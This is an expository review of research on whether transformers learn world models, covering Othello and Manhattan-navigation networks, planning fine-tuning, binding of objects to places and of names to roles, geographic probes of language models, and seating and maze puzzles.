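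The result counts against the idea that an agent could be good at a wide range of long tasks with only rules for its next action. But the agent could still ignore everything outside its affordances. Similarly, a taxi driver who can reach any address by any sensible route must know how the streets connect, but may know nothing about the footpaths in the parks. The driver's map is limited by possible actions but can be accurate within those limits.

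Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. An agent with one false street on its map will tend to fail on every task that involves that street, and adding similar tasks will not average out the error. The Manhattan network trained on random walks had clustered failures of this kind, and most of its illegal routes came from situations that were rare in training. The theorem's guarantee would not hold as stated for such a network, even if its average performance were excellent.

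Khetarpal and colleagues also tested partial models with a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. They asked a language model to predict the result of each action, and compared a search over all actions with one limited to actions the language model judged possible. With three blocks, the full search found no successful plan in four attempts, while the limited search needed 2.75 attempts on average. These results come from only four runs, but they suggest that a partial model can be more useful for planning than a full but unreliable one. The experiment does not test the theorem, because the researchers did not measure whether the language model was competent enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

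## Why the Othello and Manhattan results differ

Vafa and colleagues also applied their compression and distinction tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained on Othello. One scored almost perfectly and the other failed, although both had the same design and learned the same game. The Othello and taxi experiments therefore do not show that networks can learn games but not cities.

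### Two Othello networks with opposite results

The successful network had learned from synthetic games made up of random legal moves, and the other from championship games between people.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

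The championship network's compression score of 0.00 means that when two openings led to the same board, the network almost always allowed different continuations after each.

The researchers then repeated the Manhattan detour test, replacing some of each network's moves with other legal ones. The table shows the percentage of games that stayed legal, by the probability of a detour at each move.

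| Network and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic, random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Championship, lowest-ranked | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthetic, lowest-ranked | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, a 60-move game has none about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). The championship network completed every game without detours but only 66% of games at this detour rate, so about three quarters of the games that contained a detour must have gone wrong. The perfect score without detours may reflect a single legal game, because a network that always plays its most probable move from the start repeats the same game. On unseen games, its most probable move is illegal about 5% of the time, an error rate that would spoil nearly every full game.

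In both domains, networks trained on random data did better on distinction and detours. The synthetic Othello network resembles the taxi network trained on random walks, which also separated states almost perfectly and completed 97% of routes when there was a 50% chance of a random detour. The championship Othello network resembles the taxi networks trained on shortest paths. The two networks trained on random data still differ on compression, where the Othello network scored 0.98 and the taxi network 0.50.

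### What random play adds to the data

Random data probably has an advantage because it covers more of the possible states and transitions. Vafa told MIT that random Othello players would in theory show the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. Sensible taxi routes similarly leave out many legal turns.

Coverage matters because training reduces a network's average error on its data. If d(q) is the share of training steps spent in state q, and E(q) is the network's error there, the average is

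Σ d(q) E(q),

where the sum runs over all states. An error in a state that the data never visit adds nothing to this sum. Purposeful play also leaves gaps in the states it does visit. If experts never play a certain legal move, training pushes its probability towards zero, exactly as it does for an illegal move. Data can therefore lack states, or transitions out of familiar states, and the two gaps need not go together.

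The Othello comparison fits this explanation but does not separate it from the effect of dataset size, because the synthetic network trained on 20 million games and the championship network on only about 110,000. Training on a small number of random games does not work well. The models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on 20,000 synthetic games still made many illegal moves.

The test also favours the synthetic network. Vafa and colleagues drew their test boards from 1,000 random games, which resemble the games that network was trained on but not the expert games used to train the other. The order of moves can also reveal something about the players. Two openings may lead to the same board but suggest players with different habits, so an ideal predictor of human moves should sometimes predict different continuations, and could fail the compression test even if it represented the board perfectly.

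The taxi data allow a better comparison, because the noisy-path and random-walk networks had the same size and design. The noisy-path network trained for longer, on about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes, compared with 4.7 billion in one pass for the random-walk network, though its data had fewer different tokens, about 1.7 billion. Beckmann and colleagues could read the exact set of legal turns from the random-walk network's pattern for an intersection 99.4% of the time, but from the noisy-path network's pattern only 22.3% of the time.

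Both networks had nevertheless learned what the researchers call a goal compass, a part of the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When the researchers changed the encoded direction, the routes turned to match, with a typical error of 18 degrees in the random-walk network and 23 in the noisy-path one. The network seems to have learned from purposeful routes which way to head, but not most of the streets.

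### Three kinds of plan in equal numbers

The best-controlled study of coverage is in another domain, planning. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model with 9 billion parameters, on two problems, stacking blocks in a given order (Blocksworld) and delivering packages by plane (Logistics).

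They gave separate copies of the model equal numbers of plans of three kinds:

- **Random walks** chose any valid action at each step, and the state they reached became the plan's goal.
- **Cycle-free random walks** did the same but could not return to a state they had already visited.
- **Optimal plans** came from a standard planning program that searches for an efficient route to the goal.

All the models reached the goal on at least 97% of new problems of the familiar size. The researchers then stopped each model partway through a plan, listed every possible next action, and checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. The table shows how often it did.

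| Problem | Random walks | Cycle-free random walks | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 80% | 36% | 9% |
| Logistics | 82% | 33% | 4% |

The middle column shows that removing cycles, which was meant to reach more distant states, made the models much worse at ranking valid actions. Emami and colleagues suggest that this is because a cycle-free walk never undoes its last action, even when doing so is valid, so the model learns to treat a valid reversal as improbable. They present the results as evidence that broad coverage of states helps, but for this test, seeing every valid action taken seems to matter more than seeing many states.

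The order reversed on problems larger than those in training, which had three to five blocks. With six blocks, the random-walk model never reached the goal, while the cycle-free model reached it 53% of the time and the optimal-plan model 59%. Ordinary random walks keep doubling back and rarely get far from where they start, so they prepare a model poorly for long plans.

The type of plan had much less effect on the information inside the models. Whichever of the three types a model was trained on, linear probes could separate valid from invalid actions almost perfectly. The low scores therefore reflect how the models turn that information into probabilities, which a test based on outputs alone would not show. Gemma may also have had less to learn from fine-tuning, since it had already been trained on a great deal of text and code. The taxi networks started from random parameters, and the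 type of route they were trained on changed their internal maps as well.

### Why random walks fell short in Manhattan

The taxi network trained on random walks did not match the synthetic Othello network on compression, as it should have if random data cover a domain so well. A simple shortage of data cannot explain the difference. Spread evenly over the 21 million combinations of intersection and destination, the taxi network's training routes would visit each one more than 200 times. The synthetic Othello games contain about 1.2 billion moves, far fewer than the number of possible boards, so the Othello network never saw most boards.

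The even spread is misleading, however, because random walks rarely end far from where they start. On a regular grid, a random walk of n moves typically ends about √n blocks from its start, which is only about seven blocks for a 50-move walk. The taxi data therefore contain many visits to every street but few distant destinations. The compression test chooses states regardless of how common they are in training. In one run by Beckmann and colleagues, 83 of the 146 pairs of routes had a destination more than 40 moves away. The Othello test, by contrast, used boards from the same kind of random play as the training games.

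The full results of the experiment in which Beckmann and colleagues moved only the destination show how compression falls with distance.

| Moves to destination | Typical continuation, in moves | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
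| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

When the destination was within 20 moves, the taxi network scored about as well as the synthetic Othello network. Random walks cover the streets thoroughly, but not the combinations of a position and a distant destination. Much of the apparent exception to the coverage explanation may therefore also come from poor coverage. Training on random routes to distant destinations would test this directly. Beckmann and colleagues propose such training but have not tried it.

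**Sequence length** explains less of the difference. The last three rows have continuations of nearly the same length, but compression falls from 0.70 to 0.17. The Othello test also used long continuations. It only used boards that appeared in at least two of the 1,000 random games. Because random games soon diverge, most of these boards came from the opening, with most of a 60-move game left. Length may still make the other difficulties worse, since every extra move is another chance to fail.

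The destination also affects how the taxi network represents its position. In 800 cases, Beckmann and colleagues replaced a nearby destination with a distant one while keeping the origin and moves, and therefore the taxi's current intersection, the same. The signal for that intersection weakened in 87% of cases. But changing the destination also changes how likely the route is under the training data, so the experiment does not show that distance alone weakens the signal. This effect cannot occur in Othello, because the list of moves includes no goal. None of these studies trained a taxi network on routes without a destination, so they do not show how much of the compression problem would disappear without one.

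A more speculative explanation is that Manhattan's streets are irregular. Othello's rule about trapped discs applies everywhere on the board, but no rule predicts which corners of Manhattan have an exit to the west, so a network has to memorise the streets. The random-walk network largely succeeded, but memorising them may take up a lot of space. A linear code for the Othello board needs about two directions for each of 64 squares, or 128 in all, and Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions. In the taxi network, 90% of the variation among more than 4,500 overlapping patterns lies in 244 dimensions. When Beckmann and colleagues weakened the signal for the true intersection and added noise, the network began to make illegal turns.

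The overlap tends to be between intersections with the same legal turns. For 91% of intersections, the pattern was closer to the average for that group than to the average for any other group. The network can therefore confuse two such intersections and still make a legal turn. This map is fairly accurate, but its layout reflects the actions available at each place. Comparing a regular grid with an irregular one of the same size could show whether irregularity itself causes the crowding, but nobody seems to have done this.

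**The 1% acceptance threshold** may also favour Othello. In random play, a position with 20 legal moves gives each of them a probability of 5%, and illegal moves should be close to zero, so few probabilities should lie near the threshold. In the taxi data, a legal turn away from a distant destination becomes very unlikely as the route nears its maximum length, so more legal turns should fall close to 1%, where a small difference in probability between two histories is enough to fail the pair. For the random-walk taxi network, raising the threshold to 10% cut the compression score from 0.46 to 0.16. Vafa and colleagues did not publish the same check for Othello, so it is a conjecture that the threshold contributes to the gap.

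### The effect of more training

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a narrower taxi network on the same random walks and tested it during training. It learned which turns were legal at an intersection before it learned which intersection it was. After 3,000 updates, they could read the exact set of legal turns from its patterns for 98% of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections.

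| Updates | Intersections reliably identified | Routes with no impossible turn | Detour routes completed | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.1% | 48.5% | 29.0% | 0.08 |
| 45,000 | 97.6% | 87.0% | 59.5% | 0.33 |
| 300,000 | 99.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.48 |

One pass through the data takes about 72,000 updates, so the last row represents about four passes. The improvement after 45,000 updates shows that a network can identify nearly every intersection long before it navigates reliably. But a similar network trained for six passes scored only 0.52 on compression. More training on the same walks seems unlikely to close the gap with Othello, as one would expect if the walks lack the necessary cases.

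### Changes to the training objective and the architecture

Teoh and colleagues argue that next-token training does little to make a transformer merge equivalent histories. A transformer can attend to every earlier token, so its latest activations need not contain everything relevant. NextLat encourages merging by also training the transformer to predict its next activations.

They prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, the activations hₜ after t tokens contain everything the history reveals about the future. The proof rests on a chain,

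hₜ → xₜ₊₁ → hₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₂ → …,

in which the activations give the probabilities for the next token x, and the activations and that token together give the next activations. Repeating the two steps produces the whole future without consulting the history again.

This guarantees that the activations contain enough information, but not that they contain nothing else. Two routes to the same corner could still produce different activations, as long as both led to the same predictions. Beckmann and colleagues' results for taxi networks trained with and without NextLat fit this pattern. With NextLat, a probe could predict the next intersection 94.8% of the time, up from 81.9%, and the network got its position wrong on 0.24% of steps, down from 0.56%, but compression barely improved.

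More compact activations do not guarantee better compression either. Teoh and colleagues estimated how many dimensions each network effectively used. Training to predict several future tokens reduced the number from 160 to 58 but left compression almost unchanged.

The evidence on architecture is less consistent. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained several designs on small worlds in which an agent moves along a line. The transformer's predictions on new tasks followed the true states less closely than those of networks that pass a running summary from token to token. But in Othello, the transformer scored best of the five designs at treating identical boards alike. Architecture may matter, but these results do not suggest that it explains the difference between the Othello and Manhattan results.

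## Whether models separate space from the objects in it

A more specific criticism is that language models' world models fail to disentangle space from objects. A disentangled representation encodes different aspects of the world separately, so that a model can recombine them. Someone who knows a kitchen and knows what a cup is can picture a cup on a shelf that has never held one. A model that had learned "cup on the top shelf" and "cup on the table" as two unrelated facts would have no basis for predicting anything about a cup on the windowsill.

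Nobody seems to have published this claim in quite this form, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. The closest published argument is in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (2025), which concludes that multimodal language models (those that handle images as well as text) lack "structured spatial representations". It cites behavioural evidence, mainly that the models have difficulty with mental rotation, perspective-taking and mechanical reasoning. These failures do not establish their cause, since a model could encode places and objects separately and still be unable to rotate an imagined scene. The maze results in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, which depend heavily on how the maze is written down, do not establish a cause either.

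### A test for separation

The hypothesis can be tested if separation means that what a model learns about an object in some places carries over to places where that object never appeared. For a behavioural test, researchers could train a model on scenes where cups appear only in the left half of a room, then ask it about cups in the right half.

They could also check it in the activations. Suppose that the activations for an object o in a place q are roughly the sum of two codes,

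h(o, q) ≈ u(o) + v(q).

The difference between a cup and a plate is then the same everywhere, because the place code cancels out:

h(cup, q) − h(plate, q) ≈ u(cup) − u(plate).

If a model represents objects separately from their places, a linear probe trained to tell cups from plates on the left should also work on the right, as long as the place code does not shift the probe's output. If every combination of object and place has its own unrelated code, the probe will do no better than chance on the right. A probe trained on all the places at once could score well in both cases, so ordinary probe accuracy can't show whether the model separates objects from places. Neuroscientists call accuracy on the combinations left out of training cross-condition generalisation performance.

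Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used this measure on a non-spatial task. The model read one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "dru", answered "left" or "right", and then saw the reward it earned. From time to time, a hidden change of context reversed the correct answer for every word. A model that encodes the context separately from the words can reverse all its answers after a single mistake, while one that has stored four pairs of word and answer has to relearn each pair.

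In some sessions, Llama and Qwen models did reverse their answers at once, and their middle and higher layers encoded the context in a form that carried over from some conditions to others. The researchers selected these sessions for above-chance accuracy on the trial after one mistake, which makes the rise in accuracy on that trial, from near zero to about 80%, less impressive. Training that pushed the higher layers towards separate codes gives better evidence, because it made successful sessions 2.7 times as common. Language models can evidently keep a rule apart from the items it applies to, and doing so helps them, although people managed the inference much more often.

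### Why separate codes also need binding

Separation alone is not enough. If a model represents a scene by adding up separate codes, a cup on the left and a plate on the right become

cup + left + plate + right.

With the cup and plate swapped, the sum is

plate + left + cup + right,

which is the same. The model would know which objects and places the scene contains, but not which object is where. A usable code must also bind each object to its place.

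One solution is to multiply the codes instead of adding them. Let the codes for left and cup both be (1, 0), and the codes for right and plate both be (0, 1). Multiplying each number in a place code by each number in an object code gives a two-by-two grid. A cup on the left gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and a plate on the right gives (0, 0) and (0, 1). The whole scene is their sum, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the cup and plate gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two scenes have different codes. The top row always contains the code for whatever is on the left. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed this scheme, called a tensor product representation, in 1990.

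| How the scene is encoded | Same cup code in every place | Distinguishes the swapped scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all the codes | Yes | No |
| Unrelated code for each combination | No | Yes |
| Sum of products of place and object | Yes | Yes |

Another solution is to keep the simple sums in different slots, with "cup + left" in one and "plate + right" in another. A transformer has such slots because it computes separate activations for each token. In the sentence "On the left is a cup, and on the right is a plate", the activations at "cup" can hold the first sum and those at "plate" the second.

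### The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine

The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, built by neuroscientists, represents space separately from the objects in it and binds the two together. It is a computer model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, brain regions involved in memory and navigation. It is named after Edward Tolman, who proposed cognitive maps, and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus links events. The machine moves around a grid with an object at every point and has to predict the next object. Its input might be "banana, north, tree, east, book, south, door".

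It keeps a location code g, an object code x and a bound code p, which combines the two. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the location code from the action a alone, gₜ₊₁ = fₐ(gₜ), using the same rule for that action at every point of every grid.
2. It uses the new location code to look up a bound code in its memory, if it has visited that point before.
3. It reads the predicted object from the bound code.
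4. It compares the prediction with the actual object, corrects its estimate of the location if necessary, and stores a new bound code.

On a new grid with different objects, the machine starts with an empty memory but keeps its rules for movement. It can therefore predict that going south, east, north and west will bring it back to the first object, even if it has never encountered any of the objects.

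A four-by-four grid has 16 points and 48 possible moves between neighbours, counting each direction separately. A walk through all the points takes 15 moves. After that walk, a system that had stored only which object followed which move could predict the results of those 15 moves, while a system that had learned how the grid fits together could predict all 48, including the 33 it had never made. In tests, the machine's accuracy tracked the share of points it had visited rather than the share of moves it had made.

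The same design works for family trees, where relations replace compass directions. "Uncle" must change the location code the same way as "father" followed by "brother".

The machine was built with separate components for locations and objects, so its success doesn't show that a network trained on plain sequences would develop the same division. It was also trained on many worlds that shared a structure but contained different objects, which made a reusable location code valuable. The Othello and Manhattan networks each learned a single world, where such a code would be much less useful.

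### Discs on squares, and streets without objects

The Manhattan experiments cannot test the hypothesis. Their routes contain places and turns but no movable objects. Each route has only one destination, which changes from route to route but is always a place. False streets in a network's implied map are errors about how places connect, and a model that kept places and objects perfectly separate could equally make them.

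Othello comes closer, because its squares are places and its discs are objects in them. But the usual method trains a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. Each square can be "mine", "yours" or "empty", so the probes give 192 directions in the activations. High accuracy does not show whether the direction for "mine" on c4 has anything in common with the direction for "mine" on f6.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, probes read the squares with 99.4% accuracy after the fifth layer. When the researchers removed the directions that a square's probe used and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than a random guess. The network therefore seems to keep no second linear copy of a square's content, but this result doesn't show whether different squares share a code.

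Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such sharing. They trained one probe for the whole board, with a code rₛ for each square, a code f꜀ for each possible content, and a grid of numbers B computed from the network's activations. The probe's score for content c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f꜀,

which reads the grid in the same way as in the example of the cup and plate. It reached 99% accuracy with only 52 numbers in each square's code and two in each content's code. When the researchers plotted the square codes, the rows and columns of the board appeared in order along a curved surface, although nothing in the probe specified which squares were neighbours.

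To test whether the network used this structure, they also edited B to replace the content of one square, converted the change back into activations, and checked the network's next moves. The moves matched the altered board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares at once. Edits based on the separate probes worked about as well.

The formula by itself is weak evidence of sharing. If each square's code has 64 numbers, one can be reserved for each square, and the formula can reproduce any set of 64 unrelated probes. Lee and colleagues found that their full-size probe matched the separate probes almost exactly, and they describe it as a simple rewriting of them. The evidence for sharing therefore comes from the smaller probe, which has to describe 64 squares with 52 numbers each.

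They calculate that this probe needs 56,582 parameters, 57.5% of the 98,304 in the separate probes. That comparison exaggerates the saving. The three scores for a square matter only relative to one another, so separate probes could manage with two directions per square, or

64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters.

The saving is about 14% relative to this figure. The squares seem to share some structure, but much of the code for each square could still be unique to that square.

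Othello can test whether a code carries over from some squares to others, because its four central squares are never empty. Researchers could work out the network's code for "empty" from the other 60 squares, apply it to d4 and look at the predicted moves. After Black opens with d3, White can play c3, c5 or e3. Only c3 depends on the disc on d4, because White would capture that disc between c3 and e5. If applying the code removed c3 from the network's predictions and left the other two, the code would have carried over to a square that was never empty in training.

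### Names and roles in a family tree

The best evidence that language models separate structure from content comes from tests of relationships between people and things. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested 11 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a third that followed from them. The task had 14 versions, covering family trees, orderings such as age, interactions such as those between biological molecules, and equivalences. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

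The researchers then ran the model on the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol, but replaced its activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from another prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". If the model stores the relationship as a fact attached to Eve, such as "has mother Daisy", it should now answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. If it stores an abstract family tree and attaches names to the positions in it, Eve should take Beth's position.

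Eve took over Beth's position. The models answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol, although neither prompt said so. They still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. This held in every version of the task and for every model that could do the task.

This is close to the definition of separation given above, with positions in a family tree instead of places in a room. Qin and colleagues also found how the models combine the two kinds of information. The activations at a name are approximately a sum,

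a(name, role) ≈ code(name) + code(role).

To test this, they recorded the model's activations for one name in two roles and subtracted one set from the other. This cancelled out the name and left the difference between the roles. They then took a prompt with other names, added this difference at one name and subtracted it at another. In most of the tasks and models, the two people swapped places in the model's answers.

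In the family tree, addition doesn't cause the cup-and-plate confusion, because each name has its own token and therefore its own slot. Othello-GPT's task is harder because the activations at the latest move must hold the contents of all 64 squares at once. This may be why something like multiplication describes its board, while addition is enough for the family tree.

### Positions in a text are not positions in space

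A sceptic could object that the models track only the order in which a text mentions things. Models do sometimes link objects to places this way. Given a prompt that puts an apple in box A, a banana in box B and cherries in box C, a model can answer a question about box B by looking up the second fruit. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common finding in earlier work on language models. These order codes do not depend on what is in the boxes, but they do not represent space either, since the second object a text mentions may be on the left.

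Models probably don't rely on order alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) investigates where order fails as a prompt contains more groups of items, and proposes two alternatives. A model could find the group that contains the name in the question, or keep a pointer directly to the answer. In the family-tree experiments, order cannot explain why Carol became Eve's daughter, because the second statement in the altered prompt still began with "Beth". When Qin and colleagues rearranged the signals for token position, the models' answers hardly changed.

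Their results also suggest that a map built this way would lack coordinates. They paired the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol with a second one that made Beth Alice's mother instead of her daughter and left Carol as Beth's daughter. They then replaced the first prompt's activations for the statement about Beth and Carol with the second prompt's. If those activations recorded Carol's position relative to Alice, as coordinates would, Carol should have become Alice's sister in the models' answers. In most cases she remained Alice's granddaughter. The models seem to store separate links and combine them when a question requires it, although in some cases, mainly in family trees, the answers shifted towards those for the second prompt.

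If models handle space the same way, they would store "the cup is left of the plate, and the plate is left of the bowl" as two links and work out the relation between the cup and bowl only when asked. Nothing in such a scheme forces the links to agree. Qin and colleagues showed this by editing the information that attention retrieves about Alice. The model still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but now said that Beth's mother was Daisy. This shows that separate codes for structure and content do not guarantee coherence, though it isn't evidence that models often contradict themselves, because the edit caused the contradiction.

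### Spatial relations described in text

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on three kinds of spatial problem in English, Chinese and Arabic. In relational problems, the model read facts such as "A is left of B" and worked out where one object was relative to another. In orientation problems, it tracked a heading through a series of turns. In program problems, it followed instructions to move, rotate or reflect a point and gave the point's final coordinates. The models had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning.

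The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the relevant positions or headings. The table gives the English results for the instruction-tuned models. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts a quantity perfectly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

| Problem | Qwen, correct answers | Qwen, best probe R² | Llama, correct answers | Llama, best probe R² |
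|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Orientation | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Program | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

Llama's activations contained about as much spatial information as Qwen's, but Llama answered almost nothing correctly. Its scores are so far below guessing that it probably failed to give answers in the required form. The probe results are only moderate. The paper's text also gives 0.25 instead of 0.40 for Qwen on the program problems.

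To find out whether Qwen used the information, An and colleagues replaced activations in its middle layers with ones from a different spatial state. On the program problems, its answers moved towards those for the substituted state, most strongly in layers 14 to 18. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the main spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on program problems and 29% on orientation problems. The 29% cannot be in percentage points, since the model got at most 28% of orientation problems right, and it is hard to interpret because the model could barely do the task.

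Only 12% to 18% of the features overlapped between the three kinds of problem, which An and colleagues take as a sign of fragmented spatial representations. The hypothesis concerns a different kind of fragmentation, since a model might use unrelated codes for headings and coordinates and still keep both separate from the objects involved. The probe results also leave open whether the model separates space from objects, because the researchers tested the probes on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, without holding back particular combinations of object and place.

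The two models' weak results on spatial problems may also not apply to larger models. Qin and colleagues found reliable inference above about 10 billion parameters, and both models are smaller than that.

The hypothesis is probably wrong as a general claim about language models, because large models can attach new names to an abstract structure and answer correctly about the result. It remains open for physical space. None of the four task families Qin and colleagues used was spatial, and the study that did use space didn't test whether an object's code carries over to a new place. The method Qin and colleagues used could be applied almost unchanged to a prompt about cups and plates. If swapping the place codes of two objects made a model answer as though the objects had moved, the hypothesis would fail for space too.

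## What large models trained on text show

Othello-GPT and the Manhattan networks each learned one small world from huge numbers of moves through it. A general language model learns from text on almost every subject. It can build a map during training, as it might for the geography of the Earth, or from a prompt about a maze or a house that appears nowhere in its training data.

Researchers can rarely test these maps as thoroughly as the ones in small networks, because nobody has a complete list of the valid continuations of ordinary text. They have probed models for facts about real places and given them puzzles small enough to have known answers. Most of the models they tested came out between 2023 and 2026, and the tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the best systems may no longer have some of these failures.

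### Latitude and longitude in the activations

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama-2 models. They took this as evidence that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models".

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) applied Gurnee and Tegmark's method to models of many sizes, using their list of 39,504 place names. The researchers put each name into the prompt "Where is X in the world?" and recorded the activations at the last token of the name. They then fitted a probe, made up of one weighted sum of the activations for latitude and another for longitude, on 80% of the places and tested it on the other 20%. The probe can accurately locate the test places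 only if directions in the activations track latitude and longitude for places in general, because memorising the names used for fitting would not help.

The usual score for such a probe is R², and even a high R² allows large errors. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the spread of the true values. If the longitudes in a data set have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, an R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of

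70 × √0.1 ≈ 22 degrees,

or about 1,900 kilometres at the latitude of New York. A probe that could identify only the right continent might still score well.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, had little doubt about Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion. He pointed out that their map puts many North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. He also argued that the result was not new. Dallas and Austin often appear together in sentences about Texas, for example. Studies from 2009 and 2017 had already used simpler methods to extract rough geography from such patterns.

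The misplaced cities are weaker evidence than they seem. Many early sea charts had large errors but were still maps, and some of the errors here may come from the probe, which has to fit thousands of places with two weighted sums. An objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, is also weaker than it seems. Davis noted that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees that never joins up, so Fiji, at about 178 degrees east, and Samoa, at about 172 degrees west, are 350 degrees apart instead of 10. But the researchers chose that scale for the probe. A probe for the sine and cosine of longitude could test whether the model also encodes longitude as a circle. Matsutani and colleagues allowed for such a code when they probed a grid whose edges wrap around.

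Marcus's objection that the model may not use the coordinates is harder to answer. Davis proposed testing this by asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe misplaces and one that it places correctly. If the probe put Charleston 1,000 kilometres out to sea, a model that relied on that position should overestimate the distance from Charleston to Atlanta. Davis would have bet "very long odds" against the model doing so. A correct answer would be hard to interpret, because the probe might have misread the model's position for Charleston, or the model might have memorised the distance. But if the model's errors matched the probe's, that would be good evidence that the model calculates distances from an internal map.

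### Changing a city's coordinates

*More than Correlation* (2023) tested whether the coordinates matter by editing them. The researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last-layer activations, then used the location probe to edit the activations in earlier layers. If the classifier's answer depends on location, moving the activations towards the true coordinates should make the classifier more accurate, and giving Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires should change the answer from Japan to Argentina. The researchers also made random edits and edits in the opposite direction for comparison.

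A separate classifier can show only that information about location reaches the last layer, so the model's own answers are better evidence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes what appears to be the same study. It reports that pushing the activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models significantly worse at completing a sentence about which country the city is in. Both models had learned from objectives like next-token prediction, without the later human-feedback training that chatbots receive.

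This is evidence that the model uses the coordinates rather than merely forming them as a by-product of training. However, a model needs only a city's rough location to name its country. Nearby places also share languages, climates and histories, so an edit meant to change location may change other facts that help identify the country. The experiment does not show that a model can use its coordinates to work out a distance or a route, which is closer to what Marcus means by having a map.

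### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to general language models, using a seating puzzle small enough to have a known automaton. Three people sit in three seats, and each statement is a clue to who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the clues so far, and a new clue is valid if it leaves at least one arrangement possible.

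Before any clues there are six arrangements. The clue "B is two seats away from C" puts B and C at opposite ends, which leaves BAC and CAB. The clue "A is in seat 2" leaves the same two. After either clue, a model that keeps track of the possible arrangements should therefore accept "B is in seat 1" and reject "A is in seat 3".

| Model | Released | Complete puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
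|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 2024 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 2024 | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. According to the paper's text, no model scored above 0.40 on compression, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B. Even with that score, Qwen often gave different answers about the same state.

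The contrast between the columns probably exaggerates the incoherence. A state in the compression test can have several possible arrangements, so it is harder to keep track of than a complete puzzle, which has only one. As in the taxi tests, a single inconsistent judgement also fails a pair, so occasional slips could account for some of the low compression scores. Slips explain the distinction results less easily, because that test gives partial credit and GPT-4 still missed 44% of the continuations that should have separated one state from another.

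### One maze in two formats

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested four newer models on mazes: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all released in 2025, and DeepSeek-Chat, a service whose underlying model DeepSeek updates from time to time. The researchers generated 50 mazes of each size from five-by-five to nine-by-nine and asked the models for the shortest path between opposite corners.

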